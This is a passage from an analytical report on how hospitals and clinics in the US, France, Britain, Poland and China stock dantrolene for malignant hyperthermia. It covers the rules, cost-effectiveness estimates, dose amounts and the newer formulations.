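This arrangement can keep up with medical practice, because a new recommendation changes what inspectors expect without a change in the law, but it is also vague. *Stay on Guard Against Malignant Hyperthermia*, from the operating-theatre nurses' association AORN, warns that CMS does not tell its inspectors how to assess readiness for MH, so some might measure the distance to the cart and others might time a mock case. MHAUS benefits from the uncertainty. Its website cites deficiencies that CMS found between 2011 and 2015 and suggests that hospitals bring in one of MHAUS's own experts to prepare.

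*What is Your MH IQ?* (Watson and Brandom, 2015) reports that by 2015 most American hospitals and outpatient sites that used trigger drugs had dantrolene immediately available. The families' campaign, the inspections and presumably the fear of lawsuits all encouraged sites to stock it over the same decades, so it is hard to tell how much the inspections contributed. However, doubts about cost had led some surgery centres to go without the drug, according to *Storing Dantrolene Can Reduce Malignant Hyperthermia Fatalities, Study Finds* in Becker's ASC Review.

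### A ministerial duty in France, professional guidance in Britain

In November 1999, the French health ministry issued a circular requiring every establishment that gives anaesthetics to keep 36 vials of Dantrium immediately available. The Direction générale de la santé's *Traitement de l'hyperthermie maligne per-anesthésique* (2025) replaced the circular on 24 October 2025, keeping the duty but changing the product. The manufacturer had stopped selling injectable Dantrium in France at the end of September, and hospitals now have to buy Agilus, a newer version of dantrolene with six times as much drug in each vial. Hospitals keep half of the supply at the anaesthetic site or group of neighbouring sites, as a point-of-use stock, and the other half as a reserve in a central place that staff can reach at any hour.

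Under the note, each hospital must also write a procedure and post it in the operating theatre, stating where the drug is, how to get the reserve, and the name and position of the person responsible for the stock. Once a year the hospital must check that all the professionals involved know where the drug is and how to use it, and file a report. The hospital's director must ensure this is done, together with the pharmacist and the head of anaesthesia, and state inspectors verify it when they visit.

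A French hospital can therefore find its obligations in one short document, whereas Loma Linda's managers learned theirs from an inspector. Naming a responsible person also matters, because the stock may expire unnoticed if everybody assumes somebody else is checking it. But the ministry gives no figures on how many hospitals comply, and each hospital keeps its yearly reports in its own files, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the duty has worked better than the American system.

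The change of product shows how much a rule like this depends on its supplier. The two versions need different doses and different amounts of water, so the ministry forbids hospitals to store them together and orders them to destroy any remaining Dantrium stock of fewer than 36 vials once the new supply is in place. In October 2026, Knight Therapeutics recalled three batches of injectable Dantrium in Canada because of visible particles in the vials and told hospitals to quarantine them (*URGENT DRUG RECALL*, 2026). A hospital that had met the requirement entirely with those batches would suddenly have had no usable dantrolene.

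The United Kingdom relies on guidance from a professional body, the Association of Anaesthetists, which issued the guideline by Hopkins and colleagues. Hospitals are responsible for following it. The guideline has some force even without a ministerial order, because a hospital that ignored it would presumably have to explain why if a patient died.

Guidance seems to achieve little when hospitals cannot easily get or afford the drug, as in Poland. The European Malignant Hyperthermia Group recommends keeping dantrolene wherever anaesthetists use trigger drugs. All but five of the 238 Polish departments that Cieniewicz and Trzebicki surveyed used volatile anaesthetics, which are trigger drugs. Yet only 16% could give dantrolene within five minutes. Another 41% would have needed more than an hour, and 9% didn't know how long it would take. Poland imports the drug under a special procedure, and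 the national health fund does not cover it, so each hospital has to pay for its own supply.

### Why most Chinese hospitals had none

Chinese hospitals had no approved injectable dantrolene until 2020, because regulators had not approved the imported drug. Peking University Third Hospital says the domestic version it helped develop was approved on 21 October 2020. Livzon Pharmaceutical Group manufactures it.

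Approval alone did little at first to get dantrolene into Chinese hospitals. Between January and June 2022, 11,354 anaesthetists from across mainland China, about a tenth of the profession, answered an online questionnaire. Of these, 919 (8.1%) said their hospital had dantrolene, and another 5.6% were unsure. Respondents named 1,833 hospitals, of which 52 (2.8%) had the Chinese-made drug. Big hospitals employ more anaesthetists and are more likely to stock it, which probably explains much of the gap between the 8.1% and the 2.8%. In the four largest municipalities, including Beijing and Shanghai, 8.9% of hospitals had it, compared with 1.4% outside the municipalities and provincial capitals, and none in the northwest. The professional societies sent out the questionnaire through their social media groups, so anaesthetists interested in MH may have been more likely to answer, and the true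 shares could be lower.

In the survey, 99.3% of respondents knew which drug treats MH, and those who knew more about the disorder were no more likely to work in a hospital that stocked it. Of the 136 hospitals that had seen at least one case, at least 84 did not have the Chinese-made drug. An awareness campaign like the one MHAUS ran in the 1980s would therefore probably not be enough by itself to get hospitals to stock it. Chinese anaesthetists point instead to the rarity of MH, the price, the waste when vials expire, and the lack of a Chinese cost-benefit study.

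Several schemes try to manage with fewer stocks of dantrolene. Anaesthetists in Beijing proposed a "fire hydrant" model, in which each hospital keeps enough for the first dose (the hydrant) and a provincial emergency reserve sends the rest (the fire engine). The French rule divides the supply in a similar way but keeps both parts inside the hospital. The Beijing model costs each hospital less and still allows treatment to begin within minutes if the hospital has bought its first dose. Its supporters call it successful but have not published a comparison of death rates.

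Other schemes help hospitals that have no dantrolene. The WeChat emergency group began doing this in 2015, but it could hold only 500 members, from about 300 hospitals. *The First National Remote Emergency System for Malignant Hyperthermia (MH-NRES) in China* describes calls for help getting lost among unrelated messages. Anaesthetists also had to choose between many experts' suggestions during a crisis.

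The team at West China Hospital designed its WeChat tool to avoid these problems, and anyone can open it. The anaesthetist ticks the patient's signs, and the tool converts them into a rank from 1 (almost never MH) to 6 (almost certain). From rank 4 upwards, it displays a flashing alert and recommends dantrolene. It then uses the patient's weight to calculate the minimum number of vials for a first dose, and lists the hospitals and companies that have that many, nearest first, with their telephone numbers. The American hotline could not have done this, because its specialists have no list of Chinese stocks and most Chinese anaesthetists would have to describe the emergency in a foreign language. But the tool's list is reliable only if hospitals report every vial they use or throw away.

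The drop in deaths after the tool's launch is more direct evidence of benefit than anyone has produced for the American hotline, the inspections or the French duty, although better access to the drug cannot explain all of it. The typical wait was still about two hours, compared with MHAUS's ten minutes. Better directions to distant stocks can shorten the wait, but cutting it to minutes would require many more hospitals to buy the drug.

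## Deciding which sites must hold the antidote

According to MHAUS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, whether a facility should stock dantrolene depends only on whether it ever uses a trigger drug. A surgeon's office that uses one once a month has the same duty as a hospital with forty operating theatres.

### Drugs, patient numbers and distance

The duty could depend instead on how many patients a site anaesthetises. A stock costs every site much the same, but a busy hospital is far more likely to need it than a quiet clinic, because each anaesthetic adds to the chance. Even busy hospitals seldom use dantrolene. For *Dantrolene use across surgical and medical care at Mayo Clinic*, Cho, Weingarten and colleagues (2025) searched almost 1.2 million inpatient pharmacy records from 2010 to 2024 and found only 118 patients who had received the drug. Of these, 87 took it by mouth, so only about two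 patients a year received the injectable form.

Another option is to exempt clinics close to a hospital that has the drug. MHAUS rejects this because staff must stabilise the patient before an ambulance can move them, which may take half an hour or more and several doses. It also advises against sharing a supply between facilities, and warns that a clinic without a full stock faces "a malpractice claim, which the facility will lose". These are good reasons not to drive the patient to the drug, but weaker reasons against having a hospital next door send it over, which the accreditor QUAD A accepts for part of the supply.

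MHAUS used to recommend having dantrolene available within five minutes, but relaxed this to ten because anaesthetists now also work far from the theatres, for instance in radiology suites, and a hospital can hardly keep a large supply in every such place. One stock can therefore serve all the rooms within ten minutes of it. The *PS55 MH update* from ANZCA, the Australian and New Zealand college of anaesthetists, requires a facility to keep a larger stock if it cannot get more dantrolene within an hour.

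A rule based on drugs is easy to check because an inspector only has to look in the drug cupboard, whereas a patient count changes every year and a clinic could understate it. Taken literally, though, the drug rule would have the odd result of requiring dantrolene wherever anyone hands out Penthrox, an inhaled painkiller. Penthrox is methoxyflurane, a trigger drug that anaesthetists gave up in the 1970s because it harmed the kidneys. The European Malignant Hyperthermia Group's *Occupational exposure to volatile anaesthetics* describes the inhaler's use as widespread.

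Britain's MH registry, UKMHR, recommends keeping a first dose of dantrolene within five minutes of every location that gives general anaesthesia. Read strictly, this covers a clinic that uses only propofol, which cannot trigger MH, but not a clinic that only sedates patients and keeps succinylcholine, which can trigger it, for emergencies.

### The price of a life in surgery centres

American same-day surgery centres have long complained about the cost of dantrolene. Aderibigbe, Lang and colleagues (2014), in *Cost-effectiveness analysis of stocking dantrolene in ambulatory surgery centers*, tested whether stocking it was worth the cost. They built a decision tree, a model that follows each possible course of events (a patient reacts or doesn't, then lives or dies) and multiplies the probabilities along the way. They compared stocking every centre with the full amount MHAUS recommends against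 stocking none, which would leave centres able to offer only supportive care, such as cooling the patient and treating the high potassium.

The model's estimate is 47 reactions a year in US surgery centres. Stocking dantrolene would save 33 more of these patients than supportive care, at a cost of $196,320 per life in 2010 dollars. MHAUS announced the result under the headline *Experts Say Stocking the Drug Dantrolene Saves Lives and Money*, but on these figures stocking costs about $6.5 million a year (33 times $196,320) rather than saving money. The case for it therefore depends on the value placed on the lives saved. Henry Rosenberg, a co-founder of MHAUS, was one of the study's four authors, although the US Public Health Service supported the research.

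To judge such costs, American regulators use the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $80 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, they would together pay $8 million to prevent one expected death. Around 2010, the Department of Transportation used a value of about $6 million and the Environmental Protection Agency about $9 million. Compared with either figure, dantrolene looks like very good value at $196,320 per life saved.

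But saving 33 of 47 patients means cutting the death rate by 70 percentage points, which is plausible only if we use death rates from the 1960s. If dantrolene cuts the death rate by 21 points, the difference seen in Japan, it saves about 10 of the 47 patients (47 × 0.21). At the same total cost of $6.5 million, each life saved costs roughly $650,000, which is more than three times the published figure but only about a tenth of what the regulators would pay.

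Comparing stocking with supportive care alone also overstates its benefit, because some centres could borrow dantrolene from a hospital. The evidence on late treatment suggests, very roughly, that a stock on site lowers the death rate by ten percentage points compared with fetching the drug. The estimate of 47 reactions in surgery centres alone may also be too high, because the North American registry gains only about 14 qualifying reactions a year from all kinds of hospitals and clinics, although doctors surely fail to report many. The table shows the cost per life under these less favourable assumptions.

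| Assumption | Reactions a year | Fall in death rate | Lives saved a year | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aderibigbe and colleagues' model | 47 | 70 points | 33 | $196,320 |
| Gap seen in Japan | 47 | 21 points | 10 | about $650,000 |
| Stock on site compared with borrowing | 47 | 10 points | 4.7 | about $1.4 million |
| The same, with the registry's count of reactions | 14 | 10 points | 1.4 | about $4.6 million |

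Even the figure in the last row is below $6 million. At that value of a life, the stocks would pay for themselves by preventing just over one death a year nationwide. Aderibigbe and colleagues were therefore probably right to recommend stocking, even though their assumption about death rates was much too generous.

The choice of product could still change the answer. MHAUS's *How Much Dantrolene Should be Available in Facilities* (2018) lists three versions of the drug, and in 2016 a full stock cost $840 a year for the cheapest and $3,450 for the most expensive. If every centre bought the most expensive version, each life saved would cost well over $10 million under the assumptions in the last row, but still less than $3 million with the Japanese gap.

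### Sites that give few anaesthetics

A national total hides the differences between busy and quiet centres. Anaesthetists have calculated that stocking dantrolene at a site that uses volatile anaesthetics meets the usual standards for health spending, even if the site gives only one anaesthetic per workday. A rough check supports this. A site that gives 250 anaesthetics a year would see a reaction about once in 400 years, at the usual rate of 1 in 100,000. With the Japanese gap, its dantrolene would save a life about once in 1,900 years. At $850 a year, that comes to $1.6 million per life. The most expensive product would raise this to about $6.6 million, and a lower rate of reactions would raise it further. One anaesthetic per workday is therefore probably not far above the point where a full stock stops being worth its price.

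Many maternity units fall below that point. Most women having a caesarean are awake, with the lower body numbed by an injection near the spine, and few receive a trigger drug. Medical Xpress' *Having fully stocked cart to treat malignant hyperthermia during labor not cost-beneficial* (2018) describes a large unit that delivers 6,000 babies a year, 30% of them by caesarean and 5% of those under general anaesthesia. Such a unit would give fewer than 100 general anaesthetics a year and have about one case of MH every 1,700 years.

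Ho, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Cost-benefit Analysis of Maintaining a Fully Stocked Malignant Hyperthermia Cart*, modelled three ways to protect these patients across the United States. Each maternity unit could have its own cart fully stocked with dantrolene, rely on a cart elsewhere in the hospital, or keep only 250 mg, a first dose for a patient weighing 100 kg. Giving every unit its own cart would cost $5.9 million a year and prevent deaths and complications valued at $3.3 million. According to Stanford's medical blog, the carts would save about one life every three years, or about $18 million per life. Carvalho told the blog that more mothers die of other preventable causes. He estimated that perhaps 70% of maternity units had a protocol for massive blood transfusion, which he considered a basic way of saving lives.

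The benefit is closer to the cost than "once in 1,700 years" suggests. The researchers assumed one reaction per 170,698 anaesthetics. At the more usual estimate of 1 in 100,000, the benefit would rise in proportion to about $5.6 million, nearly enough to pay for the carts. Guglielminotti, Rosenberg and Li also pointed out in *Prevalence of malignant hyperthermia diagnosis in obstetric patients in the United States* (2020) that nobody had studied how common susceptibility is among these patients. Ho and colleagues found that their result depended mainly on how rarely maternity units use general anaesthesia. If caesareans stayed at 32% of births, the general anaesthetic rate would have to exceed 11% before a full cart was worth the money.

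Keeping 250 mg of dantrolene on the unit was the only arrangement whose benefits exceeded its cost. Staff can begin treatment at once, and the researchers recommend that a full cart reach the patient within 30 minutes. This arrangement depends on the hospital already having a cart for its operating theatres, so the finding does not apply directly to a standalone clinic. When a complicated delivery needs general anaesthesia, doctors at Stanford often perform it in an operating theatre, so the patient is near the full cart before anyone gives a trigger drug.

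### Clinics that keep succinylcholine only for emergencies

The fiercest dispute is about clinics that never intend to use a trigger drug. Many American clinics perform colonoscopies and other minor procedures under intravenous sedation. Accreditors call them class B facilities, and they typically have no anaesthetic machine and so no volatile anaesthetics. But a sedated patient can develop laryngospasm, in which the vocal cords clamp shut and block the airway. If oxygen under pressure and deeper sedation don't open the airway, a small dose of succinylcholine usually relaxes the cords quickly, and it wears off within minutes. Under MHAUS's rule, a clinic that keeps succinylcholine for this purpose must also buy a full stock of dantrolene.

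In 2017 the Society for Ambulatory Anesthesia (SAMBA), a professional body for anaesthetists who treat day patients, proposed that some clinics be allowed to keep succinylcholine for airway emergencies without stocking dantrolene. Clinics were not stocking succinylcholine because they believed they would then have to buy dantrolene. In *Succinylcholine for emergency airway rescue in class b ambulatory facilities*, Joshi, Desai and colleagues argued that laryngospasm without succinylcholine can cause more deaths and injuries than MH triggered by succinylcholine. The society also pointed to Florida, which since 2000 had required succinylcholine in certain offices without requiring dantrolene and had no reported cases of MH. In a later letter, published as *Succinylcholine Use and Dantrolene Availability*, members of the society stressed that the exemption did not cover children or clinics with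 volatile anaesthetics, and that exempt clinics should still run MH drills and arrange in advance for patients to be transferred to a hospital.

The society is right that having succinylcholine without dantrolene is better than having neither drug. Even if 1 in 807 patients were susceptible, the high estimate from recent gene surveys, and every susceptible patient reacted and half of them died, succinylcholine would kill about 1 in 1,600 of the patients who received it. A laryngospasm that nothing else has relieved is surely more dangerous.

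However, a clinic can buy both drugs. At 2016 prices, the cheapest full stock would cost a clinic with 5,000 patients a year about 17 cents per patient, and an office with 300 patients less than $3 each. Probably few clinics would give up a life-saving drug to save so little, although the wider set of MH equipment and the yearly drills add to the burden. Rosenberg, as president of MHAUS, acknowledged in *Succinylcholine Dantrolene Controversy* that people had told him of anaesthetists who did so. Nobody seems to have counted them. If they are common, the rule may lead to more deaths than it prevents at these clinics. Otherwise, the exemption mostly saves the clinics a little money.

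### How often succinylcholine alone causes a reaction

The value of dantrolene at such a clinic depends on how often patients need rescue with succinylcholine and how often those patients then develop MH. Answering questions at a meeting, SAMBA (2022) estimated that 1 in 6,000 patients needs this rescue and 1 in 15,000 of those develops MH, which is 1 in 90 million patients overall. A clinic with 5,000 patients a year would expect one case every 18,000 years. If the Japanese gap applies and the stock costs $850 a year, each life saved would cost about $73 million.

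Both numbers are uncertain. If 1 in 807 patients were susceptible and all of them reacted, the same calculation would give about $4 million per life. That is too pessimistic about succinylcholine, since many carriers never react. Rescue may also be more common than 1 in 6,000. Published rates of laryngospasm start at about 1 in 1,000, and at least a quarter of those patients receive succinylcholine, so the rate of rescue would be at least 1 in 4,000. *Supplemental Digital Content 4*, an appendix to the 2019 database study by Larach, Klumpner and colleagues, found only one set of figures from an office, where 9 of 1,126 children having their tonsils or adenoids removed needed succinylcholine for laryngospasm. None developed MH. However, children having throat surgery are at unusual risk, and the society's exemption doesn't cover them.

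Case records differ on how often succinylcholine causes MH by itself. It was the only trigger in 1.4% of likely cases in the North American registry, 1% of confirmed cases in a European series and 15.5% of confirmed cases at a Toronto testing centre, according to MHAUS. Other registry data suggest that patients given succinylcholine have a much higher risk of MH than patients who aren't. But most of those given it also breathed a volatile anaesthetic, so succinylcholine might make a reaction to the anaesthetic more likely without being able to start one alone.

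*Succinylcholine use and dantrolene availability for malignant hyperthermia treatment* (2019) identified 24 MH events after succinylcholine without a volatile anaesthetic, using three databases and the literature. MH experts judged that 13 of them required dantrolene. Fourteen patients had substantial complications and one died. The team concluded that dantrolene should be kept wherever clinicians may use succinylcholine, even if only to rescue an airway.

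These 24 events are good evidence that the danger exists, but they cannot show how often it occurs, because they come from several sources covering different populations. They also suggest that the danger is smaller than MHAUS has claimed. Rosenberg called MH "almost uniformly fatal without dantrolene", but the experts thought 11 of these 24 patients had not needed the drug.

Four members of the ambulatory society criticized the study in their letter. The database did not record laryngospasm, so the team studied patients who were hard to ventilate with a mask instead. When mask ventilation was impossible, the typical dose of succinylcholine was 100 mg, but the usual dose for laryngospasm is 20 to 30 mg. The critics knew of no MH case after a dose that low. They also objected that the study had no data from class B clinics.

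The team's reply in *Succinylcholine Use and Dantrolene Availability* noted that their data did include 24 free-standing surgery centres, although they could not tell how many were class B. They also cited two adults who had developed "almost certain" MH after 0.5 and 0.8 mg per kilogram, and whose muscle tests confirmed that they were susceptible. For a 70 kg patient, those doses come to 35 and 56 mg. Both are well below 100 mg but still higher than the dose in dispute, so the reply only partly answers the critics' objection.

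Both sides cited an editorial by Philip Hopkins, who led the British guideline. The critics quoted him as unconvinced that succinylcholine alone could trigger a life-threatening reaction. The team pointed to the rest of the passage, where he found the evidence equally insufficient to rule it out and wanted clinics to stock dantrolene until the question was settled. They also asked what staff at a clinic without dantrolene would practise in an MH drill. One doctor who signed the critical letter had also been among four who represented the society in 2012, and the team noted that those four had agreed that a surgery centre should start dantrolene before transferring a patient.

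### Who weighs the cost

When MHAUS's experts reviewed the rule, most wanted to keep it. MHAUS reports that they saw the organization's first duty as protecting patients, including those who do not know they are susceptible, and considered the cost small even if a clinic never opened a vial. They wanted death from MH to become a "never event", something that good care always prevents. The others worried about the total expense of unused stocks and about clinics doing without succinylcholine, and they strongly opposed a recommendation that lacked evidence.

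MHAUS kept the rule and left the licensing agencies and the organisations that inspect for Medicare to make decisions about costs to society. But where those inspectors simply adopt MHAUS's advice, nobody has to decide whether the protection is worth the money for a particular kind of clinic.

Some accreditors have since made that decision differently, so two similar clinics may have different duties depending on who inspects them. AAAHC follows MHAUS, but QUAD A does not. QUAD A's *Malignant Hyperthermia (MH) Requirements When There Are NO Triggering Agents Present Present*, written after corrections to its standards in July 2025, exempts facilities that keep succinylcholine only for airway emergencies from stocking dantrolene and holding drills. These facilities still need a written MH protocol and yearly staff training. Class A and B facilities are exempt from QUAD A's MH standards altogether.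 In Canada, *Malignant hyperthermia*, the accreditation standard of the College of Physicians and Surgeons of British Columbia, requires the full stock even where succinylcholine is kept only for emergencies.

A clinic can avoid the rule by using rocuronium, a muscle relaxant that does not trigger MH, instead of succinylcholine, with sugammadex to reverse it. But succinylcholine costs less and wears off by itself, and reversing rocuronium may not restore breathing at once if staff can neither ventilate the patient nor insert a breathing tube.

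Some of MHAUS's dissenting experts suggested a starter dose of dantrolene instead, to treat the patient before transfer to a hospital. A similar arrangement proved worthwhile for maternity units, and this seems a sensible compromise for a clinic that would otherwise drop succinylcholine. At 2016 prices, about 250 mg of the cheapest product would have cost around $300 a year. The same amount of the most expensive product, a single vial, would have cost $1,150, more than a full stock of the cheapest. A stand-alone clinic would also need a hospital or ambulance service that could bring more dantrolene quickly, because one dose may not control the reaction for long.

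## Setting the amount, the distance and the upkeep

A site that has to hold dantrolene must decide how much to buy and how far from the patient to keep it. It must then replace the stock every few years, sometimes when suppliers have none to sell.

### From one dose to 36 vials

The usual first dose of dantrolene is 2.5 mg per kilogram of body weight, so a patient weighing 72 kg needs 180 mg, or nine of the traditional 20 mg vials. The standard stock of 36 vials holds 720 mg, enough to give this patient four such doses, or 10 mg/kg in total. MHAUS justifies the 36-vial stock similarly, multiplying a suggested upper limit of 10 mg/kg by an average weight of 70 kg to get 700 mg.

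Heavier patients use up the stock faster. Someone weighing 120 kg needs 300 mg, or 15 vials, for the first dose. Two doses leave six of the 36 vials, less than half of a third dose. In the 2024 European guideline, Glahn and colleagues recommend repeating the dose every ten minutes until the patient improves. On that schedule, 36 vials provide the 72 kg patient with full doses at 0, 10, 20 and 30 minutes. The stock runs short at 20 minutes for the 120 kg patient, who would need 60 vials to reach 10 mg/kg. The guideline caps each dose at 300 mg, so patients above 120 kg do not use the stock any faster.

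MHAUS accepts that a patient of 100 to 110 kg may need 8 to 10 mg/kg in the worst case, which is 40 to 55 vials. It recommends stocking 36 vials, which it expects to stabilise the patient while staff obtain more.

Most patients need much less. emc's *Agilus 120 mg powder for solution for injection*, the British product information for a newer form of dantrolene, summarises case reports on 116 adults treated between 1979 and 2020. A dose of 2.5 mg/kg was enough for 58% of them. The total dose was at most 5 mg/kg in 87% and at most 10 mg/kg in 95%. By these figures, 36 vials would be enough for about 95% of adults weighing 72 kg. For a 120 kg patient, the same stock provides only 6 mg/kg, which would be too little in between 5% and 13% of cases. The true proportion of patients who need more than the stock provides may be higher, because some of the recorded treatments may have stopped when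 the supply ran out.

The reaction can also return after successful treatment. This happens in 10 to 15% of patients according to emc, or 25% according to the review *Malignant hyperthermia*. These patients need more dantrolene, but the reaction may return many hours later, so a hospital usually has time to fetch the extra doses from elsewhere.

### How much, within how many minutes

Glahn, Bendixen and colleagues (2020) set out the European rule on stocks in *Availability of dantrolene for the management of malignant hyperthermia crises*. They recommend having 36 vials immediately available and another 24 within an hour. The total of 60 vials provides 10 mg/kg for a 120 kg patient. Frassanito and colleagues explain that a site that cannot get more within 30 minutes should start with 48 vials, and one that cannot get more within an hour should hold all 60.

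ANZCA has adopted the same amounts for Australia and New Zealand. Its previous minimum, 180 mg, was enough for a single first dose for a 72 kg patient and too little for anyone heavier. The college quadrupled the minimum because patients now weigh more.

In Britain, UKMHR's *Dantrolene* bases a site's stock on the weight of the heaviest patient it treats, rather than on a fixed number of vials. Besides the first dose, which must be available within five minutes, the site needs another 3 mg/kg within 20 minutes and another 8 mg/kg within an hour. The three amounts come to about 49 vials if the heaviest patient weighs 72 kg, and 81 if the patient weighs 120 kg.

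French hospitals split their supply equally between the site and a central store, holding three 120 mg vials in each under the Direction générale de la santé's *Note d’information n° DGS/PP2/2025/76 du 24 octobre 2025* (2025). The note requires the store to be close enough for safety but sets no limit in minutes.

| Rule | Stock at the site | Reserve | Site stock for a 72 kg patient | Site stock for a 120 kg patient |
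|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHAUS | 720 mg within 10 minutes | No set amount | 10 mg/kg | 6 mg/kg |
| European group | 720 mg immediately | 480 mg within an hour | 10 mg/kg | 6 mg/kg |
| UKMHR | 2.5 mg/kg within 5 minutes | 3 mg/kg within 20 minutes and 8 mg/kg within an hour | 2.5 mg/kg | 2.5 mg/kg |
| French ministry | 360 mg immediately | 360 mg from a central store | 5 mg/kg | 3 mg/kg |

The American and European rules keep most of the drug beside the patient. The British rule keeps only the first dose there and relies on people to bring the rest, and the French rule falls in between. Judging by the published cases, the French site stock would be enough for about 87% of adults weighing 72 kg, so staff would seldom need the central store for them. For a 120 kg patient, they would need the central store before the second dose.

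No trial supports any of these amounts. Glahn and Bendixen's team searched for clinical trials and found none, so 25 members of the European group settled the recommendations through a Delphi exercise, in which experts separately rate a list of statements. For the group's 2024 guideline, 18 specialists from 15 countries scored how appropriate each statement was from 1 to 9, saw one another's anonymous scores and comments, and then scored again. This is a sensible way to learn what specialists agree on, but they could all be wrong about whether a site needs 36 vials or 24.

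Japan's specialists, by contrast, deliberately set no quantity and leave each hospital to judge its own needs (Tsutsumi et al.). They prefer a first dose of 2 mg/kg but accept 1 mg/kg, in line with the Japanese label. The smallest acceptable first dose for a 72 kg patient is therefore four vials in Japan, compared with nine under the British rule.

The American time limit also rests on expert agreement. MHAUS's advisers discussed the change from five minutes to ten at a meeting on 14 May 2011. They noted that distant rooms were difficult to supply and that the five-minute limit had not come from a consensus discussion. MHAUS has not applied the change consistently. In another answer on the same web page, it still calls for all 36 vials within five minutes of the diagnosis.

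If every half hour of delay multiplies the odds of a complication by 1.6, as in the North American registry data, and the risk grows steadily, the extra five minutes raise the odds by roughly 8%. That increase seems acceptable in exchange for a rule that hospitals can follow in a radiology suite.

### Sharing the drug around a large hospital

UKMHR's *Dantrolene Location Plan* gives the example of a large teaching hospital with 33 operating theatres. The two biggest theatre suites hold 48 vials each. Seven other places each hold a box of 12, including the emergency department, the maternity theatres, the pharmacy and the psychiatric suite used for electroconvulsive therapy. The total is 180 vials, five times the American minimum for a single facility.

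Every location has a first and a second reserve. If a 72 kg patient reacts in the maternity theatres, staff can start with nine of the 12 vials there while a colleague goes to the B Wing theatres for more. If B Wing has already used its stock, the colleague goes to A Wing. The pharmacy's reserves are two other hospitals. Staff who use any dantrolene must tell the pharmacy at once. If a location runs out, the hospital should delay non-urgent operations there until someone replaces the stock.

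One weakness of the plan is that a box of 12 vials holds 240 mg, which is a full first dose only for patients up to 96 kg. Under UKMHR's own rule, a 120 kg patient in the maternity theatres would need three more vials within five minutes. Those would have to come from another wing, and the plan doesn't include walking times. A hospital that copied the plan would need to time the journey, preferably at night, when fewer people are free to fetch the vials.

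Hospitals can also share a regional reserve. *Development of a malignant hyperthermia protocol* describes visits to the operating rooms of 11 hospitals, four of which had fewer than 36 vials. It proposes a stocked cart with regular checks of quantity and expiry dates, and recommends that one hospital keep 72 vials so it can send the extra ones to others in an emergency. This differs from the sharing that MHAUS opposes because each hospital would still have its own 36 vials.

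### Powder, water and mixing time

Dantrolene comes as a powder that staff must dissolve before injecting it, and the old form dissolves poorly. Each 20 mg vial needs 60 ml of sterile water, so the nine vials for a 72 kg patient need 540 ml and a full stock of 36 needs more than two litres. Sites need to stock this water along with the drug, because dantrolene does not dissolve completely in the salt solutions theatres use for drips. According to the MHRA's *SUMMARY OF PRODUCT CHARACTERISTICS* for Dantrium, the British label for the old form, staff must also draw each vial through its own filter, because undissolved crystals can damage the tissue around the vein.

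Two newer forms need far less water. Agilus holds 120 mg in each vial and Ryanodex 250 mg.

| Product | Drug per vial | Water per vial | Vials for a first dose at 72 kg | Water for those vials | Vials in a standard stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dantrium and similar | 20 mg | 60 ml | 9 | 540 ml | 36 |
| Agilus | 120 mg | 20 ml | 2 | 40 ml | 6 |
| Ryanodex | 250 mg | 5 ml | 1 | 5 ml | 3 |

The volume of water can do harm. SALG's *New Dantrolene formulation* (2025), a statement from a British anaesthetic safety group, describes a patient who died after an operation, probably of serotonin syndrome (a drug reaction that doctors can mistake for MH) and of fluid in the lungs caused by treatment. Doctors had given Dantrium for suspected MH, and SALG reports that it probably added to the fluid overload. Each old vial also contains 3 g of mannitol, a sugar alcohol that draws water into the blood.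 A form that needs less water makes it less dangerous to treat a false alarm, and false alarms are bound to happen because guidelines call for treatment before the diagnosis is certain.

Agilus may carry a risk of hearing loss. It dissolves more easily because it contains a cyclodextrin, a ring-shaped sugar compound. Some patients given this compound for other purposes have lost hearing at exposures similar to those from the higher recommended doses of Agilus. The loss was usually slight and temporary, and the risk is small compared with that of leaving malignant hyperthermia untreated.

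The newer forms also save time. In a laboratory simulation cited by emc, one old vial took three minutes to prepare and inject, while a vial of Agilus took just under two. At those rates, one person would need 27 minutes to give a 72 kg patient nine old vials, but less than four minutes to give the same dose of Agilus. Helpers can narrow the gap by mixing several vials at once, but Hopkins and colleagues warn that a single old vial may need five minutes of vigorous shaking. For a short-staffed clinic, changing the product could easily save more time than moving the cupboard from ten minutes away to five.

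Faster mixing means the reserve is needed sooner, though. An anaesthetist working alone with old vials would still be giving the first dose when the British 20-minute reserve arrived. With Agilus, the anaesthetist would finish in four minutes, and the European schedule calls for the next dose at ten minutes. A site that keeps only the first dose may then have nothing to give for several minutes.

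Nobody has tested Agilus in patients with MH. Its approval relies on the long record of the old form and on a study of 21 healthy volunteers that compared how the body absorbs and clears the two. Since both deliver the same drug, its speed advantage is probably real, but no one has measured how many complications or deaths it prevents.

### What a stock costs to keep

The NHSBSA's *Actual Medicinal Product pack (AMPP)*, an entry in the British health service's medicines database, lists six vials of Agilus at £2,184.85, or about £364 each. Six vials hold 720 mg and keep for three years, so a standard stock costs about £730 a year. The full European amount of 1,200 mg requires ten vials, which cost about £1,210 a year. A hospital may pay less than these list prices.

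UKMHR's example hospital would need 30 vials of Agilus to replace its 180 old ones. The new vials would cost about £10,900, or £3,600 a year, which is roughly £110 a year for each operating theatre. The cost per theatre is low because the smaller locations rely on two large stores instead of each holding a full stock.

The British label also gives the old form a shelf life of three years, though a vial may have spent some of that time with a wholesaler. A hospital that sees one reaction a decade will throw away about three stocks for every one it opens. MHAUS suggests using expired vials for practice.

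### Changing from the old form to the new

Dantrium had left the British market by July 2025, shortly before it left the French one. The last French batch expires in June 2027, so hospitals there could have both forms on their shelves for almost two years. SALG advises departments not to stock both, which is stricter than the French ban on storing them together.

Staff may make a dangerous dosing error if they remember a number of vials instead of a dose in milligrams. The first dose is still 2.5 mg/kg, but nurses who have learned that an adult needs two vials of Agilus would give a 72 kg patient only 40 mg, less than a quarter of the dose, if they picked up two of the old vials. Someone who remembered nine old vials and prepared nine of Agilus would have 1,080 mg, six times the dose. Few sites would have nine vials of Agilus on hand, so the underdose is the more likely mistake, and in a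 worsening reaction it is probably also the more dangerous one.

Written instructions can cause the same confusion. Glahn and colleagues now give doses in milligrams for every product, but UKMHR's plan still uses boxes of 12 old vials. The European Malignant Hyperthermia Group's *Recommendations* page still lists the 2020 stock guideline, which specifies 36 vials, as current. A pharmacist who ordered 36 vials of Agilus on that basis would spend about £13,000 on six times the intended amount. SALG recommends keeping a dosing table with the vials. A hospital should also replace its old posters and checklists on the day it replaces the drug.

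### When suppliers run out

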